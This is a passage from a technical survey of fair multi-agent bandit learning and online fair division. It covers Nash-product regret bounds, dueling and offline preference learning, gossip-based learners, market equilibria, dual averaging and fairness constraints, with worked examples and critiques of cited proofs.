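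*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* also uses a floor to obtain √T regret. In its model, the learner repeatedly distributes a few identical items among N people, and the regret bound is proportional to the steepest slope of the welfare function. For the p-means, the paper bounds this slope by the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. That bound holds only if expected utilities stay above the floor, and the expected utility of someone who rarely receives an item may fall below it.

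In the same model, maximising the geometric mean requires almost no learning. Each person's expected utility is their mean reward from an item times their chance of receiving one. The mean rewards scale every policy's score by the same factor, so equal chances are always best if everyone has equal weight.

When each round serves a different person, a positive lower bound on mean rewards can be essential. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* measures welfare as the geometric mean of the mean rewards of the arms pulled in a single run. If one arm has a mean of zero, pulling it once reduces the welfare of the whole run to zero.

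A learner could create a floor by adding a constant to the utilities. If the last agent in the example with one useful arm got an extra 0.1 from every arm, the most any learner could lose over a million rounds would fall from 316,000 to about 8. But this moves the agent's zero point, which can change the fair policy. The floor is harmless only if the agent's worst outcome is really worth 0.1.

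## What the learner must be able to observe: changing rewards, comparisons and local data

The algorithms in the last three sections assume that mean rewards stay fixed, that agents report rewards as numbers, and that one learner receives every report. In many applications, at least one of these assumptions fails. The interests of a news site's readers change, people in a shared office may only say which of two songs they prefer, and a hospital has data only on its own patients.

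### Rewards that change from round to round

Zhang and colleagues drop the fixed table. An adversary who knows the learner's algorithm picks a separate table of rewards X(t) for every round before the run begins. The learner competes with the single policy that would have done best over the whole run:

regret = max over p of [G(p, X(1)) + … + G(p, X(T))] − [G(p(1), X(1)) + … + G(p(T), X(T))].

G is still the geometric mean of the agents' expected utilities, but it now uses each round's rewards instead of their long-run means. With one agent, known algorithms keep this regret near √(KT). With two agents and bandit feedback, every algorithm has regret proportional to T in some environment.

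The proof compares two worlds with two arms. The second agent always gets 1 from both arms, and the first gets 0 or 1 with these probabilities:

| First agent's rewards | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arm pays | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Only arm 1 pays | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Only arm 2 pays | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both arms pay | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In both worlds, arm 1 gives a reward in 40% of the rounds and arm 2 in 50%. The learner sees only one arm per round, so its data look the same in both worlds no matter how many rounds it plays.

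The best policies are nevertheless different. The second agent's utility is always 1, so the geometric mean is the square root of the first agent's utility. This is √p₁ if only arm 1 pays, √p₂ if only arm 2 pays, and 1 if both do. The expected welfare of a policy is therefore

World A: 0.1√p₁ + 0.2√p₂ + 0.3

World B: 0.2√p₁ + 0.3√p₂ + 0.2.

Each expression is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the squares of the two coefficients. The best policy is (0.2, 0.8) in world A and (4/13, 9/13), or about (0.31, 0.69), in world B.

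The two maxima add up to about 1.0842, but no single policy has welfare in the two worlds that adds up to more than 1.0831. The learner behaves the same way in both, so its expected losses add up to at least 0.001 per round. In one of the worlds it must lose at least 0.0005 per round on average, forever. That is only about 500 over a million rounds, but it never falls. (Zhang and colleagues give a loss of 1/500 for any policy on the wrong side of a threshold halfway between the two best policies. At the threshold the loss is really about 1/2,200, which still makes regret linear.)

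The rewards in these worlds are random, but if regret averaged over reward sequences is linear, at least one sequence has linear regret, and the adversary can pick it.

The reward probabilities are constant in both worlds, so the difficulty comes from applying a non-linear welfare function to each round's actual rewards. The policy matters only in rounds where exactly one arm gives a reward, so the learner needs to know how often each arm does so alone. Bandit feedback doesn't show this, because it reveals how often each arm gives a reward but not how often both do in the same round. If welfare were the sum of utilities, the best policy would depend only on the difference between the two probabilities of giving a reward alone. That difference is 0.1 in both worlds, and the learner can calculate it from the arms' average rewards. The regret used in earlier sections also depends only on averages,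 and by that measure always pulling arm 2 would be the best policy in both worlds.

The plain product has the same problem, although the proof needs two agents who both care about the choice. Each arm now gives the agents the rewards (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. The worlds differ in how often agent 1 would gain from arm 2 in the same round as agent 2 would gain from arm 1. This happens in 5/16 of the rounds in one world and 3/16 in the other. The expected product is

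1/4 + p₁p₂/16 in the first world and 1/4 − p₁p₂/16 in the second.

An even lottery is best in the first world, and either arm alone is best in the second. The losses in the two worlds always add up to 1/64. Every learner therefore loses at least 1/128 per round in one of them, or about 7,800 over a million rounds.

Both proofs rely on the learner drawing a single arm. If a policy actually divided a resource, such as each day's airtime, listeners would experience the whole mixture and could report how much they enjoyed it. As Zhang and colleagues note, general methods for concave functions could then achieve regret of order √T. Both proofs also assume that welfare is calculated separately for each round. If it depended on each agent's total over the run, only the averages would matter in these worlds, and the learner could estimate those.

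### Learning when every arm's reward is visible

Under full information, the learner sees the whole table X(t) after choosing. A delivery company, for example, might look up afterwards how long every route would have taken. The learner can then see which payoffs occur together, and √T regret becomes possible even if the rewards change arbitrarily.

The algorithm uses the slopes of past welfare. Let gₖ(t) be the rate at which the welfare of round t rises as arm k gets more probability. For the geometric mean, this is the score of arm k, used earlier to find the best policy for a known table, multiplied by G/N. If Sₖ is the sum of arm k's slopes over all past rounds, the learner picks the policy that maximises

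p₁S₁ + … + p_K S_K + (log p₁ + … + log p_K)/η.

The first part favours arms that would have raised welfare in the past. The second part, the *log barrier*, falls towards minus infinity as any probability approaches zero, so it keeps every arm in use. The number η controls how strongly the learner reacts to past rounds.

Standard methods of this kind assume that slopes are bounded, but the geometric mean's slopes are not. Suppose one of two agents gets 1 from arm 1 and 0 from every other arm, the other agent gets 1 from every arm, and arm 1 has probability 0.0001. The slope with respect to arm 1's probability is then about 50.

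With the log barrier, each slope enters the regret bound multiplied by the probability of its arm. In the example, 50 × 0.0001 is only 0.005. The bound is of order

K log T/η + η × (sum over rounds of (p₁g₁)² + … + (p_K g_K)²).

No slope is negative, because raising an agent's utility never lowers the geometric mean. The squares in each round therefore add up to at most (p₁g₁ + … + p_K g_K)². For the geometric mean, the expression in brackets is

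(G/N) × (u₁/u₁ + … + u_N/u_N) = G,

which is at most 1. Each of the N agents contributes G/N, so the number of agents cancels. The bound is then K log T/η + ηT, and choosing η to balance the two terms gives regret of order √(KT log T).

For three arms and a million rounds, this is about 6,400 for any number of agents, ignoring constant factors. With ten agents, a bandit learner can guarantee nothing better than about 251,000, again ignoring constant factors, even if the mean rewards never change.

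The same proof works for any welfare function between 0 and 1 that is concave and never falls when an agent gains. This includes the average, the minimum and the other p-means with exponents up to 1. The plain product is not concave, so the proof doesn't cover it. With full information, a learner could still choose from a fine grid of policies using a standard method for finite lists of options, since it can work out how each policy would have done. Its regret would be of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of arms.

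Zhang and colleagues also replace the log barrier with a different penalty that suits problems with many arms and few agents. The regret is then of order K^(1/2 − 1/N) √(NT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. With three agents and 1,000 arms, the factor multiplying √T falls from about 32 to about 5.5.

Regret can be logarithmic if some agents are indifferent between the arms in every round, even if they are not the same agents each time. With at least M indifferent agents out of N, the bound is of order

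((N − M)/M) × K log T.

For ten agents, three arms and one indifferent agent, this is about 370 over a million rounds. An indifferent agent helps because it makes the welfare function more curved. If two agents both get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, the geometric mean is p₁, which is linear. If one of them gets 1 from both arms instead, the mean becomes √p₁. The algorithm plays an average of all policies, each weighted exponentially by the welfare it would have earned so far. Logarithmic regret requires e^(αG) to be concave for some positive α, and the indifferent agents ensure this for α = M/(N − M).

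Under bandit feedback, by contrast, the worst cases for the geometric mean, including the two worlds above, contain an indifferent agent. The geometric mean's curvature speeds up learning when every reward is visible, but it also makes the best policy depend on which payoffs occur together.

### Comparisons instead of numbers

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to rate one. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner plays two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. Ahmed and Ghasemi study this problem with several agents who may disagree, such as people who share an office and its background music. Each agent reports, with some randomness, which of the two arms it prefers, and the learner's goal is to maximise the Nash product.

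To form a product, the learner first has to turn preferences into utilities. Ahmed and Ghasemi assume that each agent has a favourite arm, which it prefers to any other arm more than half the time. The utility of arm k to agent i is then

2 × P(agent i prefers arm k to its favourite).

The favourite itself gets 1, since an arm ties with itself half the time. An arm that never beats the favourite gets 0.

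This fixes the unit and the zero point, but it measures how consistently people choose rather than how much they care. If someone only slightly prefers jazz to blues but always chooses jazz, blues gets a utility of 0, the same as music they can't stand, while every option gets a utility of nearly 1 from someone who picks almost at random.

#### Why learning about good arms requires playing bad ones

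In an ordinary bandit problem, pulling an arm reveals its utility to every agent. Here, the learner can measure an arm's utility to an agent only by comparing it with that agent's favourite arm. The favourite may give every other agent zero utility, in which case playing it with certainty makes the product of utilities zero. Regret averages the loss from the two arms played, so each such comparison adds at least half the best achievable product to the regret.

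The lower bound uses this conflict. A small version has four agents and four arms, where ε is a small number and "≈ 1" means so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter:

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Arm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | ≈ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | ≈ 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | ≈ 1 | 1 − 2ε | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 | 0 | 1 |

Always playing A gives a product of almost 1, and always playing B gives about 1 − 2ε. In another version of the problem, agent 3's utilities for A and B are swapped. The learner can tell the two versions apart only by comparing A or B with C, which is agent 3's favourite but worthless to the other three agents.

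Suppose there are M arms that are someone's favourite, half of them good for everyone like A and B. Finding the best good arm takes about M/ε² comparisons with C, and each costs a constant amount. Not finding it costs about εT over the run. These losses are equal when ε = (M/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of order

M^(1/3) T^(2/3).

M can't exceed the number of arms or the number of agents, so the lower bound is of order T^(2/3) min(K, N)^(1/3). For four agents, four arms and a million rounds, this is about 16,000, compared with 2,000 for √(KT). With the constants in the proof, the guaranteed loss is only about 600.

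The proof also depends on comparisons that carry no information about one another. Agent 3's choices between A and B don't reveal which of the two does better against C, though in practice they often would. If each agent's choices followed from a single underlying value for each arm, the learner could find the better of A and B by comparing them directly, without playing C. So T^(2/3) might not be the best possible rate for people whose preferences roughly fit this pattern.

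#### Two algorithms and their results

Ahmed and Ghasemi adapt Explore-First and ε-greedy. Both adaptations begin with a tournament that eliminates arms until each agent has one candidate favourite left. Every agent judges every duel, so one duel can eliminate an arm for several agents at once.

To explore, they play every arm against every favourite. To exploit, they draw both arms independently from the policy with the largest estimated product.

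Ignoring logarithms, both have regret of order

N^(2/3) K^(1/3) M^(1/3) T^(2/3) + KN/Δ²,

where M is again the number of different favourites and Δ is how far the closest preference between two arms is from 50:50. The first term is the Explore-First bound for numerical rewards multiplied by M^(1/3), because the learner must now test about KM pairs instead of K arms. It has the same dependence on T as the lower bound, but not on the number of agents or arms.

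The second term comes from the tournament, and it can be very large if an agent values two arms almost equally. With ten agents, ten arms and Δ = 0.01, it is a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. This seems avoidable, since confusing two nearly equal arms should do little harm. Ahmed and Ghasemi suggest that a better algorithm would start to maximise welfare before it had found every agent's favourite arm.

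They tested the algorithms on simulated preferences with ten agents and ten arms, averaging over 30 runs:

| | Product regret | Worst-off agent's total | Average agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Explore-First | 202 | 70,500 | 110,200 |
| Fair ε-greedy | 216 | 71,800 | 109,600 |
| Maximising the sum | 405 | 47,100 | 113,500 |
| A random agent's favourite | 577 | 73,600 | 100,100 |

The third row shows the better of two versions for each measure. Compared with maximising the sum, the first algorithm gave the worst-off agent about 50% more but reduced the average by 3%. Playing a random agent's favourite helped the worst-off agent slightly more but reduced the average by 12%. This method resembles the equal shares of probability that Caiata and colleagues propose. The difference between the two fair algorithms is well within the margin of error.

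A second test used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Ahmed and Ghasemi grouped people with similar tastes into five or ten clusters and treated each cluster as one agent. The fair algorithms had the lowest regret in both cases, although with ten clusters the random favourite was slightly better for the worst-off cluster. Every cluster counts equally in the product, so a small group with unusual tastes can have as much influence as a very large one. The researchers also moved every preference between 40% and 60% to the nearer end of that range, which made the favourites easier to identify.

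### Learning from comparisons already collected

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons to train a single reward model.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show how pooling people's comparisons can hide a compromise. Half the population gives responses A, B and C the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons between any two responses split 50:50, so a single reward model can't distinguish the three responses. If the learner records who made each comparison, it can estimate a separate set of rewards for each group. The product of the two groups'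 rewards is then 1/4 for B and 0 for A or C.

Keeping the groups separate would not help a learner that maximises the sum, because all three responses have the same total, 1. Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. If lotteries were allowed, tossing a coin between A and C would give each group an expected 1/2, the same as B.

#### Choosing a zero that the data cannot reveal

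Their main model assumes that agent i prefers response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ(a) − Rᵢ(b)))),

where Rᵢ is the agent's reward. A difference of 1 means that the agent prefers the better response 73% of the time. Only differences appear in the formula, so adding a constant to all of an agent's rewards changes none of the probabilities. No amount of data can therefore determine the zero point, which the product needs.

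Zhong and colleagues add the same constant C₀ to everyone's rewards, large enough to make them all positive, and acknowledge that the choice can change the best policy. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 before the constant is added. One response gives two agents 1 and −0.5, and another gives both 0.1:

| Constant | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26 | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 |
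| 2 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.50 | 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41 |

With the smaller constant, the product favours the equal response, but with the larger one it favours the response with the higher total. As the constant grows, the agents' utilities become nearly equal in percentage terms, and maximising the product becomes almost the same as maximising the sum. At C₀ = 10, every utility is between 9 and 11, so the product rewards balance only slightly.

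Using the same constant for everyone also makes the units matter again. Someone whose choices are more consistent has larger estimated differences in reward, so they have more influence on the result.

#### Why fixed data call for pessimism

An optimistic learner corrects its overestimates by collecting more data. When the data are fixed, it can't correct them, and a policy may look best only because there is little evidence about it. Suppose one response has an estimated value of 0.6 with a margin of 0.01, and another has 0.7 with a margin of 0.3. An optimistic learner would choose the second, which could be worth as much as 1, while a pessimistic one would choose the first, which is worth at least 0.59.

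Zhong and colleagues therefore evaluate each policy by the lowest geometric mean consistent with the data. They construct a confidence set of plausible rewards for each agent, find the combination of rewards that gives each policy its lowest geometric mean, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

Let J(p) be the true welfare of a policy, Ĵ(p) its pessimistic estimate, and p̂ the chosen policy. Then

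J(p*) − J(p̂) = [J(p*) − Ĵ(p*)] + [Ĵ(p*) − Ĵ(p̂)] + [Ĵ(p̂) − J(p̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because p̂ has the highest pessimistic estimate. If the confidence sets contain the true rewards, the third is also at most zero, because a pessimistic estimate then never exceeds the true welfare. The loss is therefore at most the first bracket, the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy's welfare. The data need to cover that policy well, but they may contain little information about poor ones.

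The size of this loss depends on how many comparisons each agent has made, n, and on how the rewards are structured. Zhong and colleagues describe each response by d features and assume that everyone's tastes are different mixtures of the same r underlying dimensions, such as brevity or politeness. Comparisons from all the agents then help to identify these dimensions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in the geometric mean is at most of order

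C* √( (r² + d r² log d / N + log(N/δ)) / n ),

where C* is larger when the data cover the best policy poorly. With 1,000 features, three dimensions, 1,000 agents and δ = 0.05, the expression in the inner brackets is about 80. Estimating each agent's rewards separately would put about 1,000 there, so sharing data reduces the error by a factor of about 3.5. With few agents, there may be no gain.

The slow rates that affect the geometric mean near zero don't appear here because C₀ keeps every utility above a positive floor. The sum and the minimum have the same bound in this model.

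In a simulation with 24 agents in three clusters, this method lost less welfare than estimating each agent's rewards separately or pooling all the comparisons. The simulated rewards had exactly the shared structure that the method assumes, so the test does not show how well it would work on real disagreements. The theory also assumes honest feedback, and Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that agents can gain by misreporting their preferences.

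Some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can produce such choices. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues average the agents' preferences for each pair of responses and look for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. This method doesn't use the product of utilities, so it loses the protection that the product gives minorities. In the example with ten agents and two arms, it would always choose the arm that six of them prefer.

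### Agents who see only their own results

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* removes the central learner. The agents pull their own arms and share estimates only with their neighbours in an unreliable network, and they may receive different rewards from the same arm. For example, the agents could be hospitals choosing between treatments, with recovery and comfort as two kinds of reward that each hospital weights differently.

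The agents try to learn the same fair policy. In the product, agent j's utility for an arm is the arm's average reward across all the agents, evaluated with agent j's weights. This protects agents who disagree about what matters, but not those who get unusually low rewards. If there is only one kind of reward, every agent has the same utility for each arm, and the product rule picks the arm with the highest average. Four of the ten agents in the earlier example would again get nothing. A shared policy makes sense for a common guideline, but a hospital with unusual patients might reasonably prefer its own.

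#### How estimates spread

Agents share information by *gossip*. In each round, every link works with probability q. An agent updates its estimate of an average by giving weight 1/N to the estimate of each neighbour it can reach and the remaining weight to its own. It then adds any change in the average of its own observations.

Suppose three agents have estimates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and no new observations arrive. If only the link between the first two works, the first moves to (2/3) × 0.3 + (1/3) × 0.6 = 0.4, and the second to 0.5. If only the link between the second and third works next, they move to about 0.63 and 0.77. The three estimates still average 0.6, and as a group they get closer to it with each exchange, although nobody collects all the data.

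Computing the product also requires estimates of the other agents' utilities, so when an agent observes a reward, it calculates what that reward would be worth to each neighbour it can reach. If a treatment scores 0.8 for recovery and 0.4 for comfort, an agent that weights them equally values it at 0.6, while a neighbour that puts 0.9 on recovery and 0.1 on comfort would value it at 0.76. The agent records both values and shares the averages through gossip.

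A simpler way seems possible because the weights never change. Each agent could announce its weights once, and the agents could then gossip about average recovery and average comfort and apply everyone's weights afterwards. Every observation would count towards every agent's utility, whether or not a link was working at the time.

#### What the regret bound guarantees

Each agent chooses its policy by adding the bonus of Hossain and colleagues to the product it estimates. Regret adds up the losses of all N agents, and its main term is of order

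(N²K/√q) T^(3/4),

ignoring logarithms. The factor 1/√q reflects the observations that an agent cannot evaluate for its neighbours when links fail. A smaller term, of order N³ log T, depends on how quickly gossip brings the estimates together.

The paper's claim that fairness raises the exponent of T from 1/2 to 3/4 is not secure. It rests on a comparison with the paper's other algorithm, which has a bound of √T but only tries to avoid arms that another arm beats on every kind of reward. As explained earlier, the argument that T^(3/4) is unavoidable does not work. The proof of the √T bound also fails, because it omits a constant term from the confidence radius. With eight agents and links that work 80% of the time, as in the paper's experiment, this term is about 54. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the radius can never become smaller than the gaps between arms, as the proof requires.

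The experiment on the Nash product used four agents, five arms, two kinds of reward, and links that worked half the time. Over 1,500 rounds, the regret of the full algorithm levelled off in most trials. Regret kept growing steadily in two reduced versions, one without gossip and one in which agents did not evaluate rewards for their neighbours. Both versions estimate the wrong averages, so they would fail even with unlimited data. The experiment did not include a central learner for comparison, so it did not measure how much welfare the agents lose by relying on local data.

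The theoretical bound guarantees nothing over such a short run. For these numbers its main term is about 27,000 before logarithms, but four agents can lose at most 6,000 in 1,500 rounds. The bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 640,000 rounds, or later with logarithms included.

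## Dividing goods among agents whose values are unknown

In the problems so far, all the agents share the result of each choice, as when every research community gets the same review format. Many other decisions give something to only one agent. A food bank, for example, must send each truckload of perishable food to a single pantry without knowing what will arrive next. It may also not know how useful a kind of food is to a pantry until the pantry has received some.

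For these problems, let K be the number of types of good and μᵢₖ agent i's mean value for an item of type k. An agent's utility is the sum of its values for the items it receives. Suppose two pantries, East and West, value deliveries as follows:

| | Bread | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| West | 0.6 | 0.4 |

### A market with equal budgets

Suppose first that the food bank knows these values and can split each good in any proportion. If agent i gets a share xᵢₖ of good k, its utility is uᵢ = μᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + … + μᵢ_K xᵢ_K. The *Eisenberg–Gale program*, named after a 1959 paper, maximises log u₁ + … + log u_N subject to the shares of each good adding up to at most 1. As with policies, a computer can solve this efficiently.

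In the example, West gets all the vegetables and the pantries split the bread. If East gets a share x of the bread, the product of utilities is

0.8x × (0.6(1 − x) + 0.4) = 0.8x(1 − 0.6x),

which is largest at x = 5/6. East's utility is then 0.67 and West's is 0.50.

A market with token money gives the same result. Each pantry has one token to spend, all the bread costs 1.2 tokens, and all the vegetables cost 0.8. East gets 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 utility per token from bread but only 0.25 from vegetables, so it spends its whole token on 5/6 of the bread. West gets 0.5 per token from either good, so it is willing to buy all the vegetables and spend its remaining 0.2 tokens on the last sixth of the bread. All the food is then sold and both pantries have spent their tokens.

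This works for any table of values. Giving agent i slightly more of good k raises the sum of logarithms at the rate μᵢₖ/uᵢ, so the best division gives each good only to agents for whom this ratio is highest. If we call the highest ratio the good's price, agent i spends

xᵢ₁μᵢ₁/uᵢ + … + xᵢ_K μᵢ_K/uᵢ = uᵢ/uᵢ = 1.

Every agent therefore spends the same amount. Agent i can't get more than uᵢ per token from any good, so the agent can't do better at these prices.

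Economists call this outcome a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (*Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, 2012) note that it is the same outcome the product rule gives for a large class of utilities, including some where goods are useful only in combination. It is also envy-free, because each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle.

### Dual averaging: value relative to what an agent has received

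The food bank can't split a truckload, but it can send East five out of every six bread deliveries. *Dual averaging* finds such proportions without solving the program in advance or knowing how often each type of good will arrive. It gives each item to the agent with the highest

(value of this item) / (average utility per round so far).

This is the ratio that sets the market price, except that it uses the agent's average utility so far instead of its final utility. An agent that has received little bids high, and its bids fall as it receives more. The name comes from the program's *dual*, an equivalent problem whose solution is a set of prices.

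Suppose East has averaged 0.36 per round and West 0.24. For a bread delivery, East bids 0.8/0.36 = 2.2 and West bids 0.6/0.24 = 2.5, so West gets it. If the averages were 0.32 and 0.26, East would win by 2.5 to 2.3. The bids are equal when East's average is 4/3 of West's, which is the ratio of 0.67 to 0.50 in the best division. Whenever the averages move away from this ratio, the next bread deliveries move them back towards it.

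When the values are known and the types arrive independently at random, the squared distance between the agents' average utilities and the optimal ones shrinks like log T / T, where T is the number of items. But the constant in the published bound grows like N⁴, where N is the number of agents. With ten agents and values between 0.5 and 1, the constant exceeds ten million, so the bound guarantees nothing even after a million items.

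### Learning values from noisy feedback

Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback*, consider a learner that doesn't know the values. It sees an item's type, gives the item to an agent, and then observes only that agent's noisy value for it. If Uᵢ is agent i's total utility after T items and G* is the highest possible geometric mean of average utilities, then

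regret = T × G* − (U₁ × … × U_N)^(1/N).

This formula uses totals over the whole run, unlike most of the regret measures in earlier sections. Only one agent gets anything in a single round, so the product of the utilities actually received in that round would always be zero.

The algorithms are wrappers around dual averaging that supply it with estimated values:

- *DA-EtC* follows the Explore-First pattern. It gives the first items to random agents, fixes its estimates, and then runs dual averaging with them. With an exploration phase of (NK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) items, its regret is also of this order, ignoring logarithms.
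- *DA-UCB* uses upper confidence bounds and updates them after every item. It has no proven regret bound, because the proof that dual averaging converges requires the values to stay fixed.
- *RDA-UCB* is a version designed for the proof. It keeps its confidence bounds fixed until the number of items of some type that some agent has received reaches a power of two, then updates them and restarts dual averaging. Its regret is of order √T, multiplied by a polynomial in N and K.

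No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT), so RDA-UCB has the best possible dependence on T. The slower rate of T^((N−1)/N) for the geometric mean comes from agents whose utilities are close to zero, whereas here every value must be above a known positive number. Yamada and colleagues left RDA-UCB out of their experiments because DA-UCB clearly outperforms it. With ten agents and ten types, RDA-UCB could restart dual averaging almost 1,000 times in a run of 100,000 items.

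They tested the other two algorithms on three sets of values, always with ten agents:

| | Source of the values | Types | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random numbers between 0 and 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Jester | People's ratings of jokes | 50 | 300,000 |
| Household | What people would pay for household items | 50 | 300,000 |

DA-EtC and DA-UCB had the lowest regret in the long run on all three, and DA-UCB generally did better than DA-EtC. A version that used its current averages without deliberate exploration was ahead at first but then fell behind. Like the greedy learners described earlier, it can stop choosing an option after a few unlucky results. A standard algorithm that maximises total utility did worse than giving items to random agents, because it left several agents with very little.

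These results are not direct evidence for the regret bounds, because DA-EtC explored for 10,000 rounds on the Uniform data, while the conditions of its theorem require more than 50,000. The researchers also rescaled the joke ratings from a range of −10 to 10 to a range of 0 to 1. A joke that leaves someone indifferent therefore counts as half as good as a perfect one, and this choice of zero point affects which division is fair.

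All three algorithms need many items of each type. But when a food-delivery platform recommends restaurants, the restaurants are the agents and the users are the items, and each user orders only a few times. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Everyone Happy*, therefore predict values from features of the item and the agent, so that an order from one user helps to predict the value of similar users.

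The learner gives each item to the agent that would raise a chosen welfare function the most, given what everyone has already received. If agent i's total so far is Uᵢ, giving it an item it values at v multiplies the product of totals by 1 + v/Uᵢ. When the welfare function is this product, the rule therefore picks the agent with the highest value relative to its total, as dual averaging does. The regret compares each choice with the best choice available at that moment, so it doesn't count the lasting effects of earlier mistakes.

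### Testing arms before assigning them

The learner can also gather information before it assigns anything, like the dispatcher of Xu and colleagues who checks city zones before sending drivers to them. Each zone can take at most one driver, and a test of a zone shows what each driver would earn there in that round. With s tests, the welfare of the round is

(1 − α(s)) × (expected product of utilities),

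where α(s) is the share of welfare lost to testing. This share starts at zero and never falls as the number of tests rises.

A small example shows what a test can be worth. Suppose there are two drivers and two zones. The first zone pays each driver 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently, and the second always pays 0.5. Without a test, every assignment gives both drivers an expected 0.5, for a product of 0.25. After a test of the first zone, the dispatcher can choose according to the result:

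| Pay in the first zone | Best assignment | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for one driver, 0 for the other | First zone to the driver who would earn 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 for both | Coin toss | 0.5625 |
| 0 for both | Coin toss | 0.0625 |

The first row has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, so the average is 0.406. The test is worthwhile if it reduces the welfare by less than about 38%.

A reasonable α depends on the number of agents as well as the number of tests, because small losses to each agent compound in the product. If testing costs each of twelve drivers 5% of their earnings, the product falls by 46% (0.95¹² is 0.54).

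Finding the best set of zones to test is difficult even when the dispatcher knows all the reward distributions. Xu and colleagues add zones one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases an approximate measure of welfare. They state that the result has at least

(e − 1)/(2e − 1) × 1/ζ ≈ 0.39/ζ

of the best achievable welfare. The number ζ is at least 1 and grows if the approximate measure overstates the true welfare. There is a gap in the proof, however. It takes the highest of several lines that touch the logarithm curve and treats the result as concave, but the maximum of several lines is convex.

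When the distributions are unknown, the algorithm uses confidence bounds, and its stated regret is of order ζ(√(NKT) + NK), ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate can't follow in general, because regret is measured against the best possible tests. If the learner's method achieves only 39% of the best welfare even with perfect information, the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round.

The experiments used simulated rewards and New York taxi data, in which a vehicle earned more from a pickup point closer to it. With 12 agents and 8 arms, the algorithm's regret after 3,000 rounds was 60% lower than that of a method that ran the same tests but then made assignments at random. In an experiment where rewards could take several values, its regret was 65% lower than that of the algorithm of Jones and colleagues, which makes no tests. Part of this 65% advantage arises because regret is measured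 against a dispatcher who can test, so the regret of a learner without tests would keep growing even if it knew every mean.

### Fairness as a constraint

A designer could instead maximise total utility and treat fairness as a condition that every division must meet. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, do this for items that arrive one at a time and whose values the learner observes only after giving them away. They consider two conditions on the probabilities with which the learner allocates each item:

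- *Envy-freeness in expectation*: no agent would expect more from another agent's probabilities than from its own.
- *Proportionality in expectation*: each agent expects at least 1/N of what it would get if it received everything.

The conditions apply to expectations because no algorithm can reliably keep actual envy below order √T. Meeting the first condition in every round keeps actual envy within a logarithmic factor of √T.

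The algorithm first gives about T^(2/3) items to agents chosen uniformly at random, which satisfies both conditions whatever the values are. It then finds the divisions that are fair for every table of values consistent with the data, and chooses the one with the highest estimated total utility. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, it is fair in every round, and its regret in total utility is of order T^(2/3).

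No algorithm can do substantially better under either condition. Suppose agent 1 values two types of good at 2 and 3, and agent 2 values both at 1. Giving agent 2 all of the first type and none of the second is fair, since agent 2 gets exactly half of its total value. But if agent 2 valued the second type at 1.01, it would also need about 0.5% of the second type to get half.

To find out, the learner has to give agent 2 roughly 10,000 items of the second type, losing 2 on each. Always giving agent 2 the extra 0.5% as a precaution would lose about 5,000 over a million items. Both losses are of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million.

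The product rule is much less sensitive to this uncertainty. If agent 2's value is really 1.01 and the learner does not detect this, the product is about 0.0025% below its maximum. The product changes very little near the best division, whereas any shortfall violates a strict condition.

Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* that regret of order √T is possible for proportionality if each agent's values add up to 1. Each agent's proportional share is then known in advance, so the algorithm only needs to estimate the values of goods that the agent receives. Envy-freeness also requires estimates of how much an agent would value the goods that others receive, and the best rate remains T^(2/3). The improved rate is mainly of theoretical interest so far. Ignoring logarithms, the full bound is N⁵K³√T for N agents and K types of good.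 Even with three agents and three types, this exceeds T until there are about 43 million items. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with N and K.

A constraint promises fairness during learning, whereas a learner that maximises the product only approaches a fair division. It also gives the highest total utility among all fair divisions. For the two pantries, maximising the total subject to proportionality happens to give the same division as the product. But if West reports its values on a scale twice as large, the results differ:

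| | East | West, on its original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Product, either scale | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Total subject to proportionality, original scale | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Total subject to proportionality, West's values doubled | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The constraint still guarantees East half of its total value, but everything above that minimum now goes to West. Making each agent's values add up to 1 removes this effect, but it assumes that everyone's total is equally important. Maximising the product does not require that assumption, and the resulting division is both envy-free and Pareto efficient. A division that maximises the total subject to envy-freeness may not be Pareto efficient, because making one agent better off can make another envious.

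### Minimum rewards when agents share an arm

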